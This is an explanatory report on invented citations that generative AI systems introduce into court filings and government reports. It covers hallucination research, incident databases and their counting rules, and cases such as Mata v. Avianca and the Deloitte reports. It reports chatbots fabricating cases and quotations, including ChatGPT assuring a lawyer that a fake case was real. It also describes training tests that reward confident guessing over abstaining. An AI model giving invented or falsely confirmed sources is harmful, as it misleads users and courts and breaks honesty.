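# Counts of AI-fabricated material in courts and government as a measure of human oversight

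## How invented sources reach official documents, and who should catch them

Since 2023, judges in many countries have found court papers that rely on decisions no court ever issued, and government bodies have published reports citing studies nobody wrote. The people responsible include lawyers, civil servants, consultants and people representing themselves in court. Typically, someone used a generative AI system such as ChatGPT to research or draft the document and did not look up the sources. Researchers keep public databases of these incidents, and the totals appear to show that people are failing to check what AI produces. Judging whether they do requires knowing how the false sources arise and who is responsible for checking a draft before it enters the official record.

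### Why a language model produces a case that does not exist

An AI hallucination is a plausible falsehood that a language model generates in the same confident style as its true statements. A chatbot without a search tool cannot look up cases, so it composes text from patterns in its training data. American case citations follow a very regular format: two party names, a volume number, the abbreviation of a series of law reports, a page, a court, and a year. A model can easily learn this format, but no pattern determines which names belong with which numbers.

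Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, trace such errors to two stages of training. In the first, pretraining, a model learns to imitate a large body of text. They compare generating true statements with a simpler task, sorting statements into valid and invalid, and prove that a model that sorts badly must also generate badly:

error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − (number of valid statements ÷ number of false ones) − δ

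The misclassification rate is how often the model mislabels statements when it is used to sort an even mix of true statements and random errors. The term δ measures miscalibration and is small after pretraining. The fraction is small wherever there are many more ways to be wrong than right. A birthday has 364 wrong answers for each right one, and a citation has vastly more. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a model that has only been pretrained should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, even if every sentence it learned from was true. Most court decisions are probably more like a stranger's birthday, which rarely appears in the training text, than like a landmark ruling that thousands of documents repeat.

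Later training could teach a model to say "I don't know", but the usual tests discourage it. Most give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an "I don't know". A model with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 points on average by guessing and zero by abstaining. Kalai and colleagues propose deducting points for errors. With a deduction of nine points, the same guess would lose eight points on average, and answering would raise the model's expected score only if it were more than 90% confident.

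In legal tests, models also tend to answer even when they don't have the right answer. Without a database, the models in *LegalCiteBench* (2026) rarely recovered the real citation and usually gave a specific wrong one. In *Commit or Abstain?*, Demir (2026) took multiple-choice questions about what a cited case had decided, removed the right answer from some of them and added the option "none of these". All six text-generating models still picked one of the listed decisions in more than a third of the altered questions. Better training may have limits. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) describes a proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can be free of hallucination on every possible input.

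Legal publishers responded with tools that search before they write. In retrieval-augmented generation, software finds documents that match the question and gives both to the model, so that it can draw on real text when it answers. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) tested products from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters. The tools available at the time hallucinated less often than the chatbot model GPT-4, but still did so in 17% to 33% of responses. Both the search and the writing can go wrong. Search software tends to rank documents by similar wording, while the relevance of a legal decision also depends on which court issued it, when, and whether a later court displaced it. For example, LexisNexis's tool answered with an abortion-law standard that the US Supreme Court had overruled in 2022, and Thomson Reuters's Westlaw tool described a paragraph of the federal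 bankruptcy rules that does not exist. Kalai and colleagues point out that the incentive to guess remains when the search finds nothing useful.

The California appellate lawyer Ehrlich (2026) writes in *How AI introduces errors into your documents* that the database restricts which cases a tool can cite but does not guarantee that what the tool writes about them is accurate. Search therefore helps most with invented cases, which are the easiest errors to find.

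### Three kinds of error

A *fabricated citation* refers to a case, law or study that does not exist. A *false quotation* attributes words to a real source that does not contain them. A *misrepresented source* is real but does not say what the document cites it for.

The appeal briefs in *Whiting v. City of Athens*, described in LawNext's *Sixth Circuit Slaps Steep Sanctions on Two Lawyers for Fake Citations* (2026), contained all three kinds of error. The lawyers cited a nonexistent 2024 decision, *Berg v. Knox Cnty.* They also attributed a sentence about frivolous claims to *Adcock-Ladd*, a real decision about calculating lawyers' fees that does not contain the sentence. Finally, they cited *United States v. Alvarez* for the rule that the First Amendment does not protect knowing falsehoods, although the lead opinion in that case rejected any such general rule. The lawyers never answered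 when the appeals court asked whether they had used AI, and the court made no finding on it. People could make all three errors before chatbots existed, though *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) describes fabrication in that period as rare.

Fabricated citations take the least effort to catch, false quotations take more, and misrepresented sources take the most. Looking up a fabricated citation usually exposes it, but free databases have gaps. In tests by Liu and colleagues, 132 genuine citations returned nothing from CourtListener, a large free archive of US court opinions, and one model wrongly flagged two thirds of them as fake. A false quotation from a real case passes the lookup, so the checker has to open the decision and compare the words. To catch a misrepresented source, the checker must read the decision and judge what it stands for. Hicks (2026), in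 *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, writes that CourtListener's own lookup tool shows whether a case exists and that the rest takes a careful read.

Ehrlich would swap the last two. He nearly filed a brief with a false quotation from a case he had already verified twice in the same document. The invented sentence summarised the ruling correctly but should not have been in quotation marks. In the tests by Liu and colleagues, however, the detector that found the largest share of errors did better on quotations, catching 95% of altered quotations and 83% of misrepresented holdings. Which is harder to catch depends on the method of checking. Someone who reads only the brief will miss a well-made false quotation because it sounds like the court. Comparing it with the decision word for word settles the matter, but no one can check for a misrepresented holding that way.

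Invented sources, the most visible error, may also be the least common in raw AI output. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) examined 5,140 references to legal provisions. Of these, 45.2% pointed to a real provision that did not support the claim, and 1.6% to one that did not exist.

### *Mata v. Avianca*

The first prominent case came from New York. Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, alleging that a serving cart had struck his knee on a flight from El Salvador. In January 2023 Avianca asked a federal court to dismiss the claim, arguing that it was filed too late under the Montreal Convention, the treaty that governs international air travel. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, had always practised in state courts, and his firm's research subscription gave limited access to federal cases. Judge Castel's sanctions opinion in *Mata v. Avianca* records what happened next.

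Schwartz used ChatGPT, which he thought was "a super search engine". He first told it to argue that the airline's bankruptcy had paused the deadline. Then he asked for supporting case law, specific holdings, and more cases, and ChatGPT generated them. (LawNext quotes another court's later observation that hallucinations are more likely when little or no real authority supports what the user wants.) His colleague Peter LoDuca, who was admitted to practise in that court, signed the filing and submitted it on March 1. LoDuca had read it for style but had not opened any of the cases.

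Avianca's lawyers exposed the problem two weeks later, when they told the court in their reply that they could not locate most of the decisions, and listed seven. The judge also searched, failed to find several, and in April ordered LoDuca to produce copies. LoDuca asked for more time, falsely claiming that he was on vacation when it was Schwartz who was away. On April 25 LoDuca filed texts for all but one of the decisions the judge had asked for. ChatGPT had generated six of them. In one, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, the passenger's name changes partway through, and Castel called the legal analysis "gibberish". The clerk of the appeals court that had supposedly issued the decision confirmed that it was not authentic. Schwartz had himself looked for the full text of *Varghese* and found nothing. He also asked ChatGPT whether the case was real, and it answered yes. LoDuca and Schwartz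 did not admit where the cases had come from until May 25, after the judge had threatened sanctions.

On June 22, 2023, Castel imposed a single $5,000 penalty on the two lawyers and their firm, and ordered the lawyers to write to their client and to each judge falsely named as an author of the fake opinions. He saw nothing improper in using a reliable AI tool. He based his finding of bad faith largely on the lawyers' conduct after the warnings, and wrote that the record would look quite different if they had admitted the truth in March or April. In *AI Hallucination Cases*, the best-known public database, Damien Charlotin counts ten fabrications, one false quotation and seven misrepresentations in the case.

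Castel attached the text of *Varghese* to his opinion, with a watermark warning readers not to cite it. According to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), Westlaw and Lexis both loaded that text into their databases, with links to the other fake cases, and removed it within days.

### The people who should catch the error

*Verification* means that a person checks AI output against the original source before relying on it. In a court case, that duty falls first on whoever signs the filing. Under Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer or self-represented litigant who presents a paper to the court certifies, after reasonable inquiry, that its legal arguments have a basis in law. Lawyers also have a duty of candour, which forbids them from knowingly making a false statement of law to a court and requires them to correct any they have made. Some rule-makers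 now make the duty to verify explicit. Florida's Supreme Court amended its rules in May 2026 to require filers to verify in their filings that the authorities they cite exist and that the citations are accurate, and Demir notes similar proposals in California and Texas.

A supervising lawyer is responsible for the work of others. Rule 11 normally makes a law firm jointly responsible for its members' violations, and professional rules require lawyers to supervise non-lawyer staff. The Sixth Circuit's *United States v. Farris* (2026) shows how weak that supervision can be. An appointed defence lawyer had a staff member upload documents to Westlaw's AI tool, CoCounsel, then spent six hours working on the resulting draft before filing it. The authorities were real, but three quotations were false, and the brief misstated the outcome of one case and the reasoning of another. The judges became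 suspicious partly because the file was still named "CoCounsel Skill Results". They removed the lawyer from the appeal and refused to pay him for it.

Once the author has submitted the document, the remaining safeguard is *detection* by someone else. The opposing lawyer has the strongest motive to look, but the extent of any duty to do so is disputed. UIC Law Library's *Hallucinated Law vs. the Duty to Verify* finds no affirmative duty to police every filing by the other side, but recent rulings come close to assuming one. In *Noland v. Land of the Free*, a California appeal, 21 of the 23 case quotations in the opening brief were fabricated, according to a law blog at the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2025). The court fined the brief's author $10,000 and refused to award legal fees to the opponents, who had not alerted the court to the fabrications. A Minnesota judge, in an order reprinted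 by the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), found it troubling that a lawyer had not read his opponent's cases and wrote that the court should not be left as "the last line of defense". Thomas Wilkinson, a member of the American Bar Association's ethics committee, objects in the ABA Journal's *More courts are coming down on 'non-offending counsel' for AI missteps* that punishing lawyers whose own submissions are accurate is a slippery slope.

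After the opponent, the next people who could catch an invented source are the law clerks, who help judges review filings and test legal arguments, and then the judge, who must decide the case on the law as it is. A judge can order a filer to produce the sources and explain them, and can impose penalties. But clerks and judges have little time for this, and Liu and colleagues cite several courts that consider themselves and opposing counsel badly placed to do the work the filer skipped.

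Sometimes every check fails. The ABA Journal describes a California dispute over shared custody of a dog in which one lawyer cited two fake cases in a letter. The opposing lawyer replied without noticing, then cited the same cases in a proposed order, which the trial judge adopted.

Government reports are checked less strictly than court filings. The drafter, who may work for an outside contractor, should open each study before citing it. A contractor owes its client accurate work and is responsible for its staff and the software they use. The commissioning office decides whether to accept the report and publish it under the government's name. Reviewers usually concentrate on methods and conclusions, and few are told to look up every reference. Readers have no duty to check, though a specialist may notice a study attributed to a colleague who never wrote it. Usually nobody involved signs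 a certificate like the one in Rule 11, and there is no opponent with a deadline and a reason to check the references.

In this report, *human oversight* means that these people can check, correct and reject what an AI system produces, and that they do so. Someone who is able to check may still not act on the result. Schwartz knew of free websites where he could look up a case, looked for one, did not find it, and relied on it anyway. A self-represented litigant may lack the means to check. Liu and colleagues report that commercial legal databases in the United States can charge up to $100 per query. In Canada, which has a free public database called CanLII, a tribunal could fairly say that checking a citation takes a simple search.

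An incident enters a public list only after someone notices it, so each entry records a check that failed and a later one that worked. The number of entries could rise because authors have become careless, because opponents and judges have become more watchful, or only because more people are using AI. A rising count alone therefore may not show that these checks are weakening.

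## What the court databases count as a case

A *recorded case* is an incident that someone has entered in a public database. The totals in news reports usually come from Damien Charlotin's AI Hallucination Cases, where each entry represents roughly one court decision, rather than one fake citation, bad filing or punished lawyer. Other lists use different rules, and two lists of American decisions can differ by hundreds of entries in the same week.

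### Charlotin's database

Charlotin is a French lawyer and data scientist who teaches legal data analysis in Paris. Robert (2026) reports in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* that Charlotin started the database in April 2025, after realising how little data existed on hallucinations in law. He finds decisions through referrals and targeted searches, and uses software to help extract and tag the details. By late November 2026 he had 2,334 cases from dozens of countries. Coverage is strongest for the United States because court information is easier to get there.

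The count depends a good deal on referrals. Charlotin credits ten of the fifty newest entries in a version of the database from early 2026 to the same contributor, Jesse Schaefer, so a few active readers can affect the total.

To qualify, a decision must discuss the use of AI more than in passing, and the court must have "explicitly found (or implied)" that a party relied on hallucinated material. An opponent's accusation is not enough. Charlotin makes an exception for some judicial decisions where someone alleged AI use but nobody confirmed it, and calls this "a judgment call on my part". The exception seems meant for rulings that judges may have drafted with AI. A January 2026 entry from the High Court of Andhra Pradesh in India gives "Judge" as the party using AI and lists four fabricated cases.

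Each row gives the court, the date, the type of party, the AI tool, the outcome and any monetary penalty. It also counts the errors by type, under headings for fabricated material, false quotations, misrepresented sources and outdated law. Anyone can download the rows as a spreadsheet. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, downloaded them on 12 October 2026 and found that only 116 of the 587 US entries involving a lawyer were flagged for a professional sanction. Many rows record a warning at most, and about three in five of the US entries concern people without a lawyer. The Decoder's *Lawyers submitted AI-generated fake legal content*, published when the database had 129 entries, nevertheless described all of them as material that lawyers submitted.

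Charlotin also sells a citation checker, PelAIkan, which he developed from the database. It is free for three documents a month, and heavier users pay, according to *Database of AI hallucinations in legal filings* (2026). He therefore gains financially when lawyers worry about fake citations, but only some of his public statements encourage that worry. Burton, in *AI Hallucinations Dominate as the Key Challenge in Legal Cases*, quotes him as saying there are "too many cases to be comfortable", but he told Robert, "I don't think there are that many cases, all things considered."

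The evidence for an entry sometimes comes from the checker, PelAIkan. In *Mendez v. City of Topeka*, a federal case in Kansas, the court never established whether the plaintiff's brief contained a hallucination. Charlotin notes this in the entry, adds that PelAIkan found at least two hallucinations, and lists the case with one fabricated citation. On a strict reading of his rule, the finding should have come from the court.

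### Lists with other rules

Matthew Lee, a barrister at Doughty Street Chambers in London, keeps a tracker for the United Kingdom. In February 2025 he knew of two or three British incidents. In October 2026 he added thirteen decisions to the tracker, bringing it to 100 entries (Lee, 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*). His rule for inclusion is much looser than Charlotin's. He includes confirmed, suspected and disputed AI errors, along with related false-citation incidents, and warns that inclusion does not establish that anyone used AI or acted dishonestly. His total counts research entries, which are not necessarily unique judgments. Charlotin's list also covers British courts (it includes *Huish v HMRC*, a tax appeal), so the same incident can appear in both.

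Liu and colleagues at Princeton compiled over 1,000 filings with hallucinated citations for their study of automated checking, partly by merging Charlotin's data with their own. *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, a summary by Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, is inconsistent about the unit. Its text refers to filings, but its chart shows "cumulative case counts". The difference matters because a lawsuit can contain dozens of filings.

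The two big American legal publishers also flag these decisions. Westlaw adds an editor's note to any decision that discusses unverified citations "likely generated by AI tools used by a party or counsel", and Lexis attaches a similar warning. Users can count the flagged decisions by searching for these notices. On 5 June 2026, UNC Law Library found 797 on Westlaw and 889 on Lexis. Charlotin's database listed 1,058 for the United States at the start of that month.

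All three count American decisions, so this is about as fair a comparison as the lists allow. Charlotin had roughly 720 federal cases and 340 state cases, while Westlaw had 645 federal and 152 state, and Lexis had 673 federal and 216 state. State courts account for more than two thirds of the gap in each comparison. The compilers broadly agree about federal courts, but Charlotin either finds more state cases or uses a looser standard for counting them.

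Another American list shows how much early counts could depend on the compiler. The law librarian Mary Matuszak had logged 485 entries by mid-July 2025, according to beSpacific's *The Interactive GenAI Legal Hallucination Tracker*, which announced that she and her colleague Jenny Wondracek would publish them. On 16 July, Charlotin had 212 worldwide. The announcement did not define an entry, so the reason for the gap is unclear. Matuszak may have searched harder, accepted weaker evidence, or counted incidents that never led to a written decision.

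### How anyone knows that AI was involved

In most entries, nobody has admitted to using AI. Charlotin told Burton that he writes "Implied" in the tool field when the court suspects AI use and no party has admitted it. Of the 342 US entries up to October 2025, Burton counted 195 marked "Implied". In another 89, a party admitted using AI without naming the tool, and 30 mentioned ChatGPT. A year later, Vaquill found a similar pattern in the 587 entries for lawyers, with 321 marked "Implied", 145 marked "Unidentified" and only 117 naming a tool. The "Implied" share can be higher among new entries. In the early 2026 version, Charlotin had marked 42 of the newest 50 that way, though he may fill in some of those later.

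A case can be counted even when the court only slightly suspects AI use. In *Nash v. Director of Public Prosecutions*, an Australian appeal from May 2023, the judges found that the authorities a self-represented man cited did not exist. They wrote that he may have had help, "including, perhaps, from an artificial intelligence program such as Chat GPT". Charlotin lists the case as "Implied".

When a cited case is wholly invented, it is usually reasonable to infer that AI produced it. A typing error does not produce two parties, a court, a year and a holding, and few people would knowingly invent a case that their opponent can look up in a minute. But courts quote the totals without saying that they rely on this inference. In February 2026, for example, the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit wrote that Charlotin "has identified 239 cases of hallucination by lawyers in the United States"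 (quoted in Vaquill).

Even when an entry names an AI tool, AI may not have produced the error. In *Gharavi v. Google*, a lawyer's declaration cited a Wisconsin criminal case that does not exist. The court attributed the mistake to reliance on Bloomberg Law, a commercial research service, and refused to impose sanctions. Charlotin lists "Bloomberg Law" as the AI tool, but his summary of the ruling mentions no chatbot.

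*State v. Smith*, which the Nebraska Supreme Court decided on 4 December 2026, is harder to classify. The court found two fictitious cases in a criminal appeal brief. The lawyer accepted that the cases did not exist and admitted that she had not checked enough, but could not explain how they got into the brief. She also said that "no generative artificial intelligence was used to write" that section. The court struck the citations and the arguments that relied on them, referred her to its disciplinary counsel, and did not decide where the citations had come from.

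Axis Intelligence included the case among 48 incidents in its tracker of AI failures and entered generative AI as the system involved. Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #22* (2026) points out that the tracker's published rules exclude judgments that identify false citations without establishing their origin. Under Charlotin's rule, inclusion would depend on whether a reader thinks the court implied AI use. The judges repeated that lawyers must verify their citations whether or not they use AI, which could be read either way. Lee could list a similar British case as a disputed incident. The same judgment can therefore be counted in one list and left out of another.

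The lawyer's denial does not prove much either. Earlier in 2026, in the divorce appeal *Prososki v. Regan*, the same court itemised 22 problematic authorities in one brief. The opposing side blamed AI, and the lawyer denied using it. Legal AI Governance's *Prososki v. Regan* records that denial in its field for the AI tool. According to Divorce.law, which cites a local television station, the lawyer later admitted in an affidavit that he had drafted the brief with a generative AI tool and had not verified the citations. Vaquill's *AI hallucination sanctions tracker*, a separate list limited to licensed lawyers, includes *Prososki* and two other rulings, one of them *Whiting*, in which the court did not decide whether AI was responsible. Vaquill keeps them because the orders discuss AI and involve the same problem, fabricated authority.

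That position is reasonable for some purposes. *State v. Smith* belongs in a count meant to measure whether lawyers look up the cases they cite, since the lawyer conceded that she had not checked properly. But it is evidence of whether people check what AI writes for them only if AI wrote the passage, and nobody has established that.

Fabricated citations were rare before chatbots, but Liu and colleagues give an example from December 2009, when a federal court in Puerto Rico discussed a made-up citation in *Gonzalez-Ayala v. United States*. That case doesn't belong in a list of AI hallucinations. However, a judge who came across the same citation in 2026 would probably suspect a chatbot, and Charlotin could then list the decision as "Implied". Some entries may therefore be human fabrications, though probably only a few.

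Liu and colleagues ran their automated checker on federal appeal briefs from before 2022 and found more than ten smaller errors that people had made. One brief gave a volume number as 216 instead of 276, and another quoted "jurisdiction over" where the court had written "jurisdiction of". Similar errors in a brief filed today could be mistaken for AI errors.

### Errors in real sources

Most of the lists also cover misrepresented sources. Liu and colleagues call this error content misrepresentation, one of five types in their classification. In their example, from *Jakes v. Youngblood*, a lawyer cited a real Pennsylvania decision, *Blackwell v. Eskin*, for a rule about what a defamation plaintiff must prove, but the decision does not discuss that point. The other types are citations that match no case, citations that match a different case from the one named, wrong page numbers and altered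 quotations.

Charlotin would put the *Blackwell* error under "Misrepresented". According to Burton, 91% of Charlotin's US entries up to October 2025 involved fabricated cases or citations, so about 9% qualified on other grounds. The Seventh Circuit's *Jones v. Kankakee County Sheriff's Department*, for instance, is listed only for two false quotations. Lee includes similar incidents. Doughty Street Chambers describes one from the UK Intellectual Property Office, in which a list of real cases included three quotations that were not in the decisions.

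Some entries contain no citation error. In *Matter of Weber*, a New York dispute over a trust, an expert witness had used Microsoft's Copilot to cross-check his damages calculation. He could not recall what he had typed or explain how Copilot had reached its answer, and the court ruled the AI-assisted evidence inadmissible. Charlotin lists it as an "unverifiable AI calculation process". The case involved a failure to check AI output, but including it means the total is not a count of "fake citation cases".

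Errors are hardest to attribute to AI when the cited source is real. Lawyers were overstating what cases had decided long before chatbots existed, so a misrepresented holding is weak evidence by itself of whether a person or AI wrote it. If these errors make up a growing share of the entries, attribution to AI will depend more on admissions and on the court's impression of the document.

### Several filings, one lawsuit

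In *Mid Central Operating Engineers v. HoosierVac*, a lawyer admitted that he used AI to draft several briefs without verifying the citations. Three of the briefs each contained a different fake case. Charlotin's database has one entry for the final decision, listing "Fabricated Case Law (3)" and a $6,000 penalty. The entry links to an earlier recommendation that the lawyer pay $5,000 for each violation. The dispute would count as three if the database counted filings, or at least two if it counted written rulings.

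Some lawsuits seem to have produced more than one entry. Charlotin adds "(2)" to some names, such as *Hobbs v. Goncharko* and *Button v. Jimison*, apparently to mark a second decision in the same dispute. He lists *Polite v. TitleMax* for a January 2026 ruling that refused a request to amend a claim and noted that the court had already dealt with hallucinated cases in an earlier motion. But he combines two Florida lawsuits, *Hodges v. Meridian Waste* and *Rieske v. AFS*, in a single entry.

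There are also signs of clerical error. *Future Field Solutions*, a Maryland case, appears twice for 23 January 2026, with slightly different spellings of the defendant's name and slightly different lists of errors. The court may have issued two orders that day, but a duplicate entry is at least as likely. An entry may also rest on a ruling that never took effect. Charlotin lists a California dispute over a swim and tennis club based on a tentative ruling, which the court never adopted because the party withdrew the motion.

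These irregularities are unsurprising in a list that one person maintains from thousands of documents, and they may be small relative to the total of 2,334. But they mean that one entry is only approximately one decision, and that nobody can convert the total into a number of filings or lawsuits without reading the decisions.

### Which counts go together

| List | One unit | Evidence of AI use |
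|---|---|---|
| Charlotin | Usually a court decision, in any country | The court found or implied it, with some exceptions |
| Lee | A research entry; several may concern one judgment | Suspected and disputed use also qualify |
| Liu and colleagues | A filing in the text, a case in the chart | Partly Charlotin's entries, so partly his rule |
| Westlaw and Lexis, as counted by UNC Law Library | A US decision carrying the publisher's warning | The publisher suspects it |
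| Vaquill | An order concerning a licensed US lawyer | The order discusses AI, even if the court did not decide |

Adding any of these totals together would count many incidents twice. The Princeton compilation contains Charlotin's data, so its figure of over 1,000 does not independently confirm his. Westlaw, Lexis and Vaquill draw on the same American decisions that he does, and Lee's British entries overlap with his. To produce a combined total, someone would have to match the lists case by case.

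Comparisons between countries are no safer. Charlotin lists 1,492 entries for the United States (as of October 2026) and Lee lists 100, but this fifteenfold difference doesn't reliably measure how much more common the problem is in American courts. Lee accepts suspected and disputed incidents that Charlotin's rule would exclude, while Charlotin finds American decisions more easily than those of other countries. These differences skew the comparison in opposite directions, and neither compiler has measured by how much.

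Charlotin's count is most useful for comparing one country's decisions over time, using the date of each decision. Even then, a change means that courts wrote more or fewer decisions about hallucinated material, or that he and his contributors found more or fewer of them. To turn the count into a failure rate, one would need to know how many bad filings led to each decision, and in *HoosierVac* there were three.

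## Invented sources in government reports, prosecutions and rulings

An invented source enters the court databases only if a judge writes about it, and most government documents never come before a judge. A health ministry can cite a nonexistent study in a report, or a prosecutor can rely on a nonexistent case in an internal file, without any court mentioning it. Nobody appears to keep a systematic register of these incidents. The public learns of them mostly from journalists, academics and people suing the government.

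### Reports and policies

In May 2025 a US presidential commission led by the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., published the "Make America Healthy Again" (MAHA) report on chronic disease in children. A week later the news site NOTUS reported that seven of its more than 500 references appeared not to exist. The epidemiologist Katherine Keyes, listed as an author of one of them, said she had not written it. The Washington Post then found that some reference links contained a tag that OpenAI's software adds to sources. The White House blamed "formatting issues", and the government released a corrected version with the same conclusions. The tag is good evidence that someone used ChatGPT to collect references, but not that AI wrote any of the text.

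Outside contractors can introduce the same errors. *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report* (Paoli, 2025) describes two reports that governments bought from the consulting firm Deloitte. The Australian government paid about $290,000 for a 237-page study of its welfare compliance system, published in July 2025. A researcher found that it cited academic papers that do not exist and included a made-up quotation from a federal court judgment. A revised version then appeared on the government's website without announcement. In it, Deloitte admitted using Azure OpenAI, a Microsoft service that runs OpenAI's models. The firm had to repay part of its fee.

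The other report was larger and took longer to catch. The Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador paid just under $1.6 million for a 526-page plan for its health workforce and released it in May 2025. In late November a local news outlet, the Independent, reported that the plan drew on made-up papers in its cost-effectiveness analyses and credited real researchers with work they had not done. The plan listed Gail Tomblin Murphy, an adjunct professor of nursing at Dalhousie University, as an author of a nonexistent paper with six other people, only three of whom she had ever worked with. Deloitte Canada said it had not used AI to write the report but had "selectively" used it to support a small number of citations. Paoli does not say how many papers were invented. When he wrote, the original report was still online and nobody had announced a refund.

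Deloitte said the corrections to both reports did not affect the findings. This is hard to accept for the Canadian report without seeing the replacement sources. If a conclusion about cost-effectiveness came from a paper that does not exist, it has no support unless the firm finds a real paper that reaches the same conclusion.

A court has discussed the references in only one of these documents, the teen pregnancy policy of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS). Congress funds the Teen Pregnancy Prevention Program and reserves most of the money for repeating projects that rigorous evaluation has shown to work. In late June 2026, HHS announced new funding terms and cancelled most existing grants within 72 hours, according to *Hennepin County v. HHS*, a page by Public Citizen, an advocacy group that opposes the policy. The terms required grantees to teach "body literacy", an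 understanding of how a healthy body works. In the funding notices, HHS conceded that the country had almost no educational standards for the subject, and it cited seven articles in support of body literacy.

Kate Talmor, a lawyer for the local governments and organisations that sued, looked up all seven and said in a sworn declaration that she could not find five of them as cited. Two appeared to be completely made up. The other three had not appeared in the journals that HHS named, although other journals had published articles with similar titles. Crosscheck's article *The Footnotes Were the New Part* (2026) adds that the real articles did not support the department's claims either. For example, HHS cited a study of sexually transmitted infections among adults with multiple partners for a point about adolescents' decisions. The number of fabricated citations is therefore two or five, depending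 on whether a citation counts as fabricated when another journal published an article with a similar title.

On 19 August Judge Cooper (2026), in *Order on Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, barred HHS from carrying out the policy until a final ruling. He granted the request only in part and did not restore the cancelled grants. In the opinion explaining his order, he called references of this kind "a hallmark of AI-generated citations". He wrote that the studies "appear" not to exist or not to support the claims, based on an early record that the government had barely contested. He made no finding about how the references arose. Crosscheck overstates the opinion by describing it as a finding that the department built its policy on citations that do not exist.

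The false references were also a small part of his reasoning. He objected that HHS had left key terms undefined, had not acknowledged that it was changing its policy, and had not addressed evidence that abstinence-only teaching is ineffective. The department would probably have lost this round even if all seven footnotes had been accurate. Georgetown Law's docket shows that the two sides were still filing papers about the grant money in mid-September.

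Crosscheck rightly points out that the false references took the place of missing evidence. The law required evidence that a method worked, and HHS had chosen a method with almost none. If someone at the department did ask a chatbot for studies, it was most likely to invent them when few real ones existed, as a court quoted by LawNext observed about case law.

### Prosecutors and government lawyers

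The Crown Prosecution Service (CPS), which conducts most criminal prosecutions in England and Wales, twice had to explain citations of nonexistent cases to the High Court in 2026. *CPS puts another fictitious case before High Court* (Rose, 2026) describes the second instance, which arose in a challenge to the decision to continue prosecuting a boy for an offence he allegedly committed when he was 11. A senior prosecutor's written reasons for that decision cited *R v J*, supposedly a 2024 judgment, three times. Both sides agree that no such judgment exists.

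According to Bot Mutiny's *CPS Prosecutor Relied on Nonexistent Case in Decision to Prosecute Child* (2026), the prosecutor compiled the record on 21 April, and a Chief Crown Prosecutor confirmed the decision six days later. The boy's lawyers received the record on 7 October. By 15 October they had found the fabricated citation, *R v J*, and the prosecutor had made a witness statement about it. She said that she had meant *R v JTB*, a House of Lords decision from 2009. The boy's lawyers answered that the legal propositions she had attributed to *R v J* were not in *R v JTB* either, which would mean that her correction misrepresented a real case.

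In their judgment of 29 October, the judges called the explanation "unsatisfactory" but held that it made no difference to the outcome. They considered whether the principles in the record were wrong in law, regardless of what the prosecutor had cited for them, and rejected the criticisms of those principles. The judges did not mention AI or explain how the citation got into the record. The court therefore established that a prosecutor relied on a nonexistent case when deciding whether to prosecute a child, but not that a chatbot supplied it.

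In the earlier incident, an extradition appeal, the CPS accepted that AI may have been the source of two invented cases. Legal Futures' *CPS admits putting hallucinated cases before High Court* reports that a CPS lawyer cited them in 2025 in the grounds for opposing the appeal, and that a junior barrister for the prosecution then repeated them in a second document. They were in the papers when the court considered whether to let the appeal go ahead, and nobody noticed. The same barrister later questioned them internally, shortly before the other side did. The prosecution left them out of its main written argument in February 2026 but did not tell the court why.

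The CPS blamed "human error in the failure to verify the authorities", and the judge accepted its apology. Matthew Lee, the barrister who keeps the British tracker, commented that later readers may assume someone has already checked a case because they have seen it more than once. CPS managers also reviewed 78 other cases handled by the same lawyer and reported no similar problems. Such reviews are valuable because they cover documents that nobody had complained about, and few organisations publish the results. But this one covered only one lawyer's files, so it is weak evidence about the rest of the service.

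The US Justice Department's internal ethics watchdog, the Office of Professional Responsibility, announced on 17 November 2026 that it had referred two department lawyers for possible professional discipline over their use of AI, according to ABA Journal's *2 DOJ lawyers face potential discipline over AI use* (2026). Only one of them had filed invented material. Raw Story's *Trump DOJ watchdog flags own lawyers over AI fabrications, lies to court* (2026), which relays reporting by Bloomberg Law, says that he used AI to draft a court filing with made-up quotations and then misled the court about it. The watchdog found that he had acted "knowingly and intentionally". The other lawyer had breached a protective order by uploading documents to a public AI program.

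The watchdog did not name either lawyer. Bloomberg Law noted that the first summary fits Rudy Renfer, a veteran civil lawyer in a federal prosecutor's office in North Carolina, who had filed a faulty brief in *Fivehouse v. U.S. Department of Defense*. Renfer said at a hearing on 10 March that he had accidentally overwritten an earlier version of the brief and "felt panicked", according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Lawyer Quits Before Judicial Scolding for AI Brief Error* (2026). He had AI rewrite it and filed it believing he had reviewed it. He also said he was leaving the office, though Raw Story writes that the office let him go.

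The magistrate judge ordered senior leaders of Renfer's office to attend the hearing and warned that the office itself could face sanctions unless it showed that the incident was a one-off and not part of a wider failure of supervision, FindLaw reports. In April a federal judge formally reprimanded Renfer. Mealey's *Judge Reprimands Former U.S. Attorney For 'Particularly Odious' AI Conduct* (2026) reports that the judge thought Renfer's position made the errors worse, but that he had already suffered serious consequences.

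Other incidents are much less well documented. Klemchuk's *More Than a Fine*, a law firm's article on the Renfer case, mentions two assistant city attorneys in New Orleans who resigned over misusing AI in federal court filings. The City Attorney confirmed that the court had imposed a sanction but did not name the lawyers. It is unclear from the article whether they cited invented cases, or how many.

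A court can also adopt a government lawyer's error. In the Georgia case *Payne v. State*, invented cases from a prosecutor ended up in the trial court's order. Invented cases also entered a court order in the California dog-custody dispute, but in a criminal case they can help keep someone in prison.

### Judges and arbitrators

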